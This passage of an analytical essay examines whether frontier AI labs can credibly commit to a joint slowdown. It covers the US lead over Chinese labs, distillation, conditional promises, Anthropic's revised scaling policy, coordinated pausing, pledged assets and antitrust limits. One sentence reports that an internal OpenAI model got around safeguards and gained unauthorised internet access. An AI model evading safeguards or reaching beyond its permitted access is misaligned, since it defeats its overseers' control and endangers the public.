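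The labs' position in 2026 is much closer to the insulin race than to the moratorium. They already sell their products, their expected profits are enormous, and a slowdown would affect their main business, whereas the moratorium covered only two kinds of experiment. The NIH, which funded the biologists, did not care which university cloned a gene first, but a lab's shareholders care a great deal whether it falls behind. The biologists' example is therefore good evidence that experts can stop together when the pause is brief and they lose little by it, but it is little evidence about whether companies would accept a long and expensive slowdown.

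### Outsiders and the American lead

Even a cartel whose members all keep to their agreement can fail if outsiders take their customers. Chinese producers of vitamin B6 raised their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel soon gave up. More than a third of the 81 convicted cartels tried to hold back outside competitors by buying them, refusing to license technology to them or starting price wars against them.

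Chinese developers are the outsiders who most worry American labs. Because of them, Amodei would limit any slowdown to the length of the US lead. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he argued that a longer slowdown would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

To see what this limit implies, suppose that American labs are L months ahead and that, in a full race, both sides make one month of progress each month. The American labs then slow to a fraction s of full speed, while the Chinese labs continue at full speed.

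1. The lead shrinks by 1 − s each month, so it disappears after L / (1 − s) months.
2. Over that time, the American labs fall behind their original schedule by 1 − s each month. The total delay is therefore (1 − s) × L / (1 − s), which is L.

Labs with a six-month lead could slow to half speed for a year before losing it, or to three quarters of full speed for two years. Either way, they would gain six months. To gain the year or two that Amodei wants, they would need a lead that long or some restraint from China.

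The best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. These models trail the strongest American ones by some months. In early December 2026 the leading one was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Once a model is published, no penalty that American labs might impose can stop people from running it, because users do not need anyone's permission and the developer cannot take the model back.

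### How distillation changes the limit

The lead also depends on how much the followers learn from the leaders. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from distilling their models to build competitors. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

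The importance of distillation is disputed. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

Distillation shortens the American lead, but it also makes Chinese progress depend on American progress. Suppose a share m of Chinese progress comes from copying American models and slows down when American progress does. The lead then shrinks by only (1 − s)(1 − m) months each month, and the total delay the American labs can gain rises from L to L / (1 − m). With a six-month lead, they could gain a year's delay if m were one half, compared with six months if m were zero.

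Nobody has measured m, and a follower that could no longer copy might put more effort into its own research. Still, the common complaint that Chinese labs copy American models is partly in tension with another common complaint, that they would race ahead if American labs slowed down. The more Chinese labs rely on copying, the less they could gain on American labs by continuing alone.

### Critics of a joint slowdown

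On the day Amodei published his proposal, David Sacks and other prominent technology figures argued that a slowdown would let adversaries without the same qualms catch up. Sacks also wrote that if the labs did not start pacing themselves voluntarily, people would know the idea was a "bid for regulatory capture" (companies shaping rules to suit themselves) or an "election-season psyop".

His challenge is a reasonable test of sincerity, but refusing it would not prove a lab insincere. In the models described earlier, a lab may sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still lose by slowing down alone. But labs can do some things without waiting. According to the Associated Press, Altman said that OpenAI did not need legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

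Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected on behalf of outsiders in democratic countries. He said that a handful of powerful labs in one country would agree on standards and on how fast the technology should advance. He thought that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. Cartels have often used their agreements to shut out competitors, so a smaller lab might reasonably suspect that a speed limit would protect the companies already ahead.

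The labs could reduce that suspicion by applying the limit only to models above a certain capability level, so that companies behind the frontier could catch up. But if too many did, there would be more frontier labs to watch, and some might not want to sign.

### Bringing China in

Amodei's own answer to the problem of outsiders is to seek agreements with China, starting with the easiest. He described four levels:

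1. Governments ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
2. They agree to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body.
3. They set a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves.
4. They substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or pause it.

He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other. He argued that a country gives up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress. This is true only if its rival also slows, which is harder to verify than a missile cap because experiments inside a data centre are much harder to count.

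Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told the Associated Press that coordination on this scale was currently "highly unrealistic." She is probably right about a general pause. A ban on helping people make biological weapons is more plausible, because neither government wants terrorists to have them or would have to slow its own labs much.

### Two rivals withhold a discovery

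Anthropic and OpenAI recently showed a narrower kind of restraint. On 5 December 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they restricted access to the findings. They said they were adding safeguards against their models helping people develop new attacks.

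The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both now plan to switch to those standards earlier, in the first half of 2027.

The government had a large part in this. The two labs told US officials before they told the public. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked them to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the labs' restraint was voluntary and how much was a response to a powerful agency.

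The companies also gave up fairly little by withholding the findings. A lab gains some prestige by publishing a new way to break encryption, but it could face lawsuits and public anger if criminals used the method, and its own systems depend on the same cryptography. Neither company has said that it delayed a model. The statement is encouraging evidence that fierce rivals can coordinate quickly over a specific danger, but it doesn't show that they would give up sales to do so.

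Two labs also cannot keep such a secret for long if others can discover it. Each of them found weaknesses without the other's help, so a third developer with a model of similar ability could probably do the same. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The labs' silence gives banks, governments and software companies time to replace the weak algorithms, but only until an outsider finds the same flaws.

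## Conditional promises, escape clauses and pledged assets

A conditional commitment is a promise that binds a lab only if its rivals act the same way or if some stated event occurs. A lab that fears being overtaken by careless rivals can promise to hold back only while they do too, or reserve the right to loosen its safeguards if one of them releases a dangerous model without safeguards.

### Going first or waiting

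In the earlier example, each lab earned 10 a quarter when all kept a promise and 6 when all raced. Suppose there are only two labs, and a lab that holds back alone earns 2 because customers move to its rival. The effective discount factor is again 0.73.

1. A lab that goes first gives up 4 in the first quarter.
2. If its rival joins in the next quarter, both earn 10 from then on. The extra 4 a quarter is worth about 10.8 today, so the lab ends up 6.8 ahead.
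3. If the rival never joins and the lab has promised to hold back regardless, it loses 4 every quarter, or 14.8 in today's money.
4. An unconditional promise therefore pays only if the lab thinks its rival is at least 69 per cent likely to join.
5. If the promise lapses after one quarter without a response, the lab can lose only 4, and a chance of 37 per cent is enough.

A lab that promises to hold back as soon as its rival does never risks holding back alone and earning only 2. But if both labs promise this, both can keep racing without breaking their word. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a similar weakness. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not. Hassabis also left open who would start when he gave a qualified yes at Davos to a pause that all the other big labs joined.

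Both leading labs have since taken small steps on their own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the first main stage of building it, until at least January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

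Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors. Amodei has proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The difference suggests that a lab will do much less alone than it would if its rivals had to do the same.

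Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened that day, so investors do not seem to have considered a six-week delay a serious loss. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might have reacted very differently to a year's delay.

Amodei argues that a lab can get its rivals to adopt a practice by adopting it first. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that researchers like and that cost little, but it is less likely to work for a long slowdown, because a rival could gain more customers by continuing at full speed than it would lose in recruits.

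### Clauses that let a lab relax its safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

1. It would rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed.
2. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
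4. It would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The clause soon drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). One argument for it is that a careless lab gains less by skipping safeguards if its rivals can respond, much as a sugar refiner gained less from a secret discount that others matched. Because OpenAI would acknowledge the change publicly, everyone would also learn at the same time that it had changed its rules.

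But the clause makes the least careful lab the benchmark for everyone else. If several labs had similar clauses, each might judge it harmless to relax its own commitments, even though four labs that each added one percentage point to the chance of a disaster would together add about four points. Also, OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the four conditions.

OpenAI may soon change the clause. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the whole framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, which gives some idea of how much computing a rival could save by not using it.

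An escape clause in a lab's voluntary policy may also not release it from its legal duties. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements, and in it the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds further safeguards. That commitment does not depend on what rivals do, and California requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. But OpenAI has wide discretion over what level of risk counts as acceptable.

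Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require a rival to have released anything dangerous.

Meta built the comparison into its definition of danger. Under its framework of the same month, a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. A model that merely matched what people could already do with a rival's model might fall below the threshold. In that case, Meta would not need to invoke an exception or announce that it had relaxed its rules.

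Anthropic has gone furthest in separating what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives recommendations for keeping catastrophic risk low but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The 2025 version describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic would therefore have to delay training or deployment if the safeguards were not ready.

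The company amended the policy several times. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It also extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, eight days before its next security standard first took effect, the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers the standard had to withstand.

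Anthropic determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and dropped the promise to wait.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others kept going, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier.

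*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes another justification. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause if it declared that a model had crossed a higher threshold. This gave it a reason not to make that declaration, which could mislead outsiders about the danger.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. He now thinks specific commitments of this kind were a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. He has also argued that people should judge each revision on its merits. He says he would have favoured a far less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat every later change with suspicion.

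Critics argue that Anthropic abandoned the promise when keeping it might have become expensive, which is when such a promise matters most. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the commitments Anthropic gave up include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Some outsiders also recall Anthropic staff telling them to treat the policy as an explicit commitment and hold the company to it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers made a similar criticism.

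Anthropic's reasoning about rivals fits the theory, because an unconditional promise is worth little if a lab will abandon it once others pull ahead. But the company concedes in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A footnote in the old policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, so it could have kept the promise until that happened. Changing the rule beforehand gave other labs reason to doubt that any of its burdensome promises would last.

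### What replaced it

Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. At least 200 employees see each full risk report, so if the public version were misleading, many people could notice. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

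The remaining commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if progress has roughly doubled, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Anthropic has three commitments that depend on its competitors:

- **If it is clearly ahead**, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
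- **If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures**, it will delay until its own are at least as good.
- **If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost**, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to wait if it is level with three careful rivals and one careless one. A promise that depends on every rival behaving well becomes less likely to bind as the number of rivals grows. If each of four rivals has an independent 80 per cent chance of showing that its safety measures are strong, the chance that all four do so is only 41 per cent.

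Anthropic also decides for itself whether a condition applies, and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the risk report. If they rely heavily on the argument that other labs are creating the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, must also approve it. This is a useful check, but it gives rival labs no say in the decision.

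The new policy still leaves an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, because a declaration can trigger a delay or an outside review. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count as a dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It said the threshold had proved difficult to define. The following month, it privately estimated that AI had sped up its research by just under a factor of two.

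Anthropic can pause even when the policy does not require it to, as it did in November. But its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed the July version as the latest (Anthropic, 2026), so the 14-day wait is not yet part of the policy.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a more reciprocal arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
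2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work.
4. Developers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume the work only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

A lab that pauses alone for three months falls three months behind. If its rivals pause too, it keeps its place, so it has less reason to hide the result. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes developers comply:

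- **Public pressure.** Each lab decides for itself whether to pause and risks criticism if it does not. Customers, at least, have shown little sign of caring.
- **An agreement between developers.** The labs settle the conditions for a pause beforehand. They would still need a way to penalise one that carried on, and competition law might forbid the agreement.
- **A shared auditor.** One auditor tests every participant's models, and all of them pause if any model fails. The labs would not have to show one another their models, but one that disliked a verdict could dismiss the auditor.
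- **A legal duty.** The law requires developers to test and to pause. This would probably be the hardest version to ignore, but it relies on a third-party enforcer.

False alarms are a problem for every version. If five labs each test four models a year, and 5 per cent of safe models fail, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one unnecessary pause each year. Labs could require a second test before stopping, but a dangerous model would then stay in use longer.

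The labs might also disagree about which work is related. If a lab described the dangerous method in enough detail for rivals to identify it, the description could help them reproduce it. If the warning were vague, each rival could decide that its own project was different. A lab with good safeguards would want to resume quickly and resent waiting for a less careful competitor. Any lab might also test less thoroughly if a failed test would stop its most valuable project.

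In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might meet its critical cybersecurity threshold, which it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, other labs would have paused related work if Astra had failed the agreed tests, but no agreement required them to do anything.

### A promise to help a rival finish

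OpenAI made a different kind of conditional promise in its 2018 Charter. It would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

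To carry out this promise, OpenAI would have to conclude that a rival was close to success, shared the right values and took safety seriously. It could avoid the obligation by doubting any one of these. The promise would also be most expensive just when it applied, because OpenAI, which investors value at more than a trillion dollars, would have to give up the race that justifies that valuation.

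The rival might also refuse the help. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. The board was not invoking the Charter, but a leading lab could also hesitate to let a competitor's staff see its research. OpenAI is not known to have invoked the clause.

If every lab made this promise and kept it, the leader could slow down near the end without fear of losing. But each lab would have more reason to race beforehand, because the first to reach the trigger would gain its rivals' help as well as their customers. Labs could reduce this incentive by agreeing to share the winner's profits, so that the others would lose less by coming second.

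### Assets that a lab would forfeit

Rulers once handed over relatives as hostages to guarantee a treaty. The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business in *Credible Commitments* (1983), where a hostage is an asset that a party forfeits if it breaks its word.

Suppose a supplier spends 30 on equipment that is useful to only one customer. If the customer cancels, the supplier loses the 30, so it may charge more to cover the risk or refuse to buy the equipment. If the customer pledges 30 beforehand, the customer bears that loss instead and will cancel only if going ahead would cost it more than 30. The supplier can then buy the equipment and charge less, so both may gain.

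The party holding a valuable hostage may be tempted to invent a breach as an excuse to keep the hostage. A good hostage is therefore worth a lot to the party that pledges it and little to the party that holds it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the one the other ruler would be less tempted to keep.

| Asset | Who might hold it | Who would rule on a breach |
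|---|---|---|
| Cash bond | A bank or another neutral trustee | An evaluator or arbitrator, with a court behind them |
| Shares in one another's companies | Each lab | Nobody, unless a breach makes a lab forfeit its shares |
| Test plans published in advance | The public | Evaluators, customers, staff and rivals |
| Research secrets, for release after a breach | A trustee | An evaluator or arbitrator, with a court behind them |

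**Bonds.** In the earlier example with a detection lag of two quarters, breaking the promise was worth 2.6 more than keeping it. A bond of about 2.8, less than one month's profit, is enough to close that gap if the lab forfeits it after two quarters, whether or not the rivalry has ended by then. With a lag of four quarters, the bond would have to be about 13.3, or four months' profit.

Rivals can't retaliate once the race is over, but a trustee would still hold the lab's bond. If the lab could recover its bond as soon as the race ended, it would have to pledge about 42 in the second case instead of 13.3. A lab might still break its promise and forfeit the bond if it expected to win a far larger prize.

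The labs would need to choose the recipient carefully, because rivals who stood to receive the money would gain by accusing one another. They could send it to a fund for safety research instead, as long as the evaluator ruling on the breach did not depend on the fund. A lab that disputed the ruling would probably ask a court to block the payment, and the arrangement would then depend on an outside enforcer again. Software could pay out automatically for a breach that it could verify, such as a missed publication date, but it could not judge whether a lab's safeguards were adequate.

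**Shared equity.** Suppose each of two labs owns 20 per cent of the other. A lab that cheats alone earns 16 while its rival earns 2. The cheater keeps 80 per cent of its own profit and receives 20 per cent of its rival's, for a total of 13.2. The immediate gain from cheating falls from 6 to 3.2. If the winner of the race collects 100, it keeps 80 and the loser gets 20, so a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning is worth 3 instead of 5.

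Owning shares in one another changes each lab's incentives without anyone having to detect or judge a breach. The labs need courts only to protect their ownership of the shares, as any investor does. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, but those stakes do not give Anthropic the same interest in their success. Labs that owned large parts of one another might also compete less on price and quality, and they could still agree to take risks that mainly threatened the public.

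Before it begins training a model, a lab can publish the tests it will run and the results that would make it stop. Anyone can then see if the lab later changes the rules to let a model pass. The lab thereby pledges its reputation, which is a weak deterrent if customers do not care about a breach.

A lab could pledge more by giving a trustee valuable research secrets to publish if the lab cheated. Publication would be a severe penalty, but it could help every rival, including developers outside the agreement, build more powerful models. Rivals would also have a strong reason to allege a breach.

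A safer method is for a lab to publish a cryptographic hash of its training plan at the start and show the plan to an evaluator later. The hash is a short string computed from the plan that does not reveal the plan's contents. The evaluator could use it to confirm that the lab had not rewritten the plan, but would still have to find out whether the lab had followed it.

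## Antitrust law as a limit on private punishment

Competing labs would have to agree on several of the arrangements that would make their promises harder to break, such as a joint pause, a shared auditor or a boycott of a lab that cheats. American antitrust law restricts such agreements. The labs' own customers can therefore sue them for keeping a promise of this kind, a risk the Maghribi traders did not face.

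### What courts condemn outright and what they weigh

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts do not read the words literally. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, examining the market and asking whether the agreement hurts competition more than it helps.

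Three labs that agreed on a minimum subscription price would break the law even if they spent all the extra money on safety research. If the same three labs built a shared test for dangerous capabilities, a court would probably look at the test's effects before deciding whether it was legal.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private parties can also sue. California or a lab's subscribers could therefore still sue a lab that had an assurance from one federal agency. A private plaintiff who wins receives three times its losses.

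### When a group may punish

In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose members designed and made women's clothes, tried to stop other firms from copying their designs. It built a private system of enforcement:

1. The Guild's shoppers visited stores and reported any copies they found.
2. Its tribunals, which allowed appeals, decided whether a garment really was a copy.
3. Members refused to supply any store that would not cooperate.
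4. The Guild audited its members' books and heavily fined those who went on supplying a banned store.

More than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, over half of them only because the Guild threatened to stop supplying them. The system had nearly everything that multilateral punishment requires in theory, including a penalty for second-order free-riders, those who don't help punish violators.

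In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the Guild's boycott of retailers selling copied designs was illegal. The Court described the Guild as "an extra-governmental agency" that ran its own courts and punished offenders. The Guild argued that it was only protecting its members from piracy, but the Court said the boycott would have been unlawful even if every state had banned copying. By that reasoning, labs that boycotted a rival could not defend themselves merely by proving that the rival had broken a sensible safety promise.

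The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest owned a purchasing cooperative, which expelled one of them, Pacific, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits, which had come to about $10,000 in a year. An appeals court held that the expulsion was illegal *per se*. The Supreme Court reversed, saying the *per se* rule should not apply unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something firms needed to compete.

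Under these two rulings, the expulsions that would best deter a breach are also the most likely to be illegal. Removing a lab from the Frontier Model Forum as it now operates would probably be lawful, because the lab would lose little. The expelled lab would still have a better case than Pacific had, because the Forum's members together hold a large share of frontier AI. If the Forum pooled scarce computing power, the threat of expulsion would be a stronger deterrent, but an expulsion would be harder to defend in court.

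An agreement among chipmakers to cut off a lab would most closely resemble the Guild's boycott. A supplier acting alone can generally choose its customers, as De Beers did when it dropped Gitanjali, unless it refuses to sell in order to gain or protect a monopoly.

A safety purpose does not exempt a boycott from antitrust law either. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that gas companies would not supply gas for its burner because a trade association had refused the burner a seal of approval. It said the association's tests were arbitrary and influenced by the manufacturer's competitors. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. So an evaluator can probably publish a verdict on each lab and let customers decide how to respond, but companies that agree not to deal with any lab that fails are taking a serious legal risk.

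Antitrust law does not prohibit the penalty used in the earlier calculations, in which every lab drops its restraint and races, because each lab is then simply competing. The legal problem is the agreement that the threat of racing is meant to protect.

### How exposed each promise is

Felstead, whose 2025 paper is the most detailed treatment of the subject, distinguishes between decisions a lab makes alone and agreements it makes with its rivals. The table extends his analysis to the five kinds of promise. The ratings are judgements, since no court has ruled on any of the five.

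| Kind of promise | Risk if a lab acts alone | Risk if labs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Almost none | Low, unless the documents reveal prices or launch plans |
| Sharing information | Low | Low for safety findings, higher for release dates, prices and product plans |
| Admitting evaluators | Almost none | Low for shared tests, higher if one lab's failure obliges another to stop work |
| Holding back a release | Almost none | High, because the labs are agreeing to limit what they sell |
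| Pacing | Almost none | Highest, because the limit covers the labs' whole development effort |

Even sharing safety findings needs some care, because a lab that lets a rival test an unreleased model also shows the rival what it is about to sell. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that this worry may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. Neither company has confirmed this, and both also had trade secrets to protect.

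The four versions of coordinated pausing carry different antitrust risks. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. A contract to pause together looks like a plain limit on output, which courts ordinarily condemn *per se*. Labs that sign separate contracts with a shared auditor and accept objective tests can reasonably argue for the rule of reason, but one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work. Labs that pause because a statute requires it do not violate antitrust law.

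Felstead also examines OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI could stop competing with a safety-conscious rival on its own, but it could hardly assist that rival without the rival's consent. With that consent, the two companies would have an agreement under which one of them leaves the market.

Conditional promises are harder to classify. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. That statement describes one company's own plans, but if its rivals replied with matching promises, a plaintiff could call the exchange an offer and an acceptance. The FTC has also taken action against companies that invited a competitor to fix prices, even though the competitor did not accept.

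Felstead identifies a deeper problem in the same article, which is that each step labs would take to make a pause hold also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Labs would commit to the pause in detail, notify one another of failed tests, verify compliance and penalise a lab that defected. They could make their arrangement vaguer to reduce the legal risk, but it would then be harder to tell whether anyone had broken it.

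### Whether safety counts as a defence

Labs that persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason would still have to show that their agreement had benefits the court could consider. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association forbade its members to bid against one another on price. It argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the country.

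Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to the labs because the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But the fact that the danger falls mostly on outsiders may weaken the labs' case. Courts readily accept that an agreement can help competition by giving buyers a better product, as a shared test that makes AI agents more reliable would. A pause that lowers the risk of a pandemic mainly protects people who are not buying anything, and it is much less clear that a court is allowed to weigh their safety against the subscribers' loss.

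Even a suit that the labs would probably win could make an agreement unstable. In the earlier example, a lab earned 10 a quarter when all complied, 16 when it cheated alone and 6 when all raced. Suppose each lab also bears an expected legal cost, *l*, in every quarter under the agreement. A secret cheater bears it too, because it is still a party. If the others detect a breach after one quarter, the lowest discount factor that sustains the agreement rises from 6/10 to 6/(10 − *l*). At a legal cost of 1, this minimum is 0.67, and the effective factor of 0.73 is still high enough. At a cost of 2, the minimum is 0.75, so 0.73 is too low to sustain the agreement.

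### The suit over pacing

Six days after the statements of 12 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google in a federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for these services. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies made the deal largely through those public statements. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

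The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI safety is too important to leave to "private self-serving agreements" among the most powerful technology companies, but his clients' legal claim is that AI will improve too slowly.

The plaintiffs first have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than that competitors behaved alike. Four chief executives who praise the same idea on the same day may each just agree with it. Their statements are also vague, which makes them weak evidence of a contract as well as weak promises. The plaintiffs could point to the training delays that OpenAI and Anthropic later announced, but each company presented its delay as its own decision.

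The plaintiffs must also show a loss, which means estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged deal. If they showed, for example, that 20 million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $720 million.

No ruling on the suit was publicly known by early December 2026. If the judge lets the suit proceed, the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand the companies' internal messages about pacing. Managers who expect that may avoid discussing a slowdown with rivals at all.

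### The labs ask for an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem in his essay, where he asked the government to mediate the labs' discussions or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. His reply conflicts with Amodei's request if he meant an agreement on speed, but not if he meant testing and inspection, which carry little legal risk.

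The request soon looked broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration compared them to incumbents digging a moat against competitors. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned whether companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption were sincere. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

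Antitrust reformers also opposed the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse, though they also proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Cohere's Aidan Gomez had objected on behalf of smaller labs that would have to follow rules their larger competitors wrote.

History supports the critics' suspicion. One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed to a long record of industries using safety to justify standards that shut out competition. A joint slowdown would also let labs spend less on research without losing ground to one another, so even a lab that did not care about safety might want one. But the critics have not shown that this is the labs' motive, and a lab that sincerely feared a disaster would ask for much the same thing.

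*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) argues for legislation to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Anthropic told the government in 2024 that clearer rules would help determine whether labs could collaborate on safety standards. A cautious company lawyer has good reason to object to an arrangement that might survive in court, but only after years of litigation.

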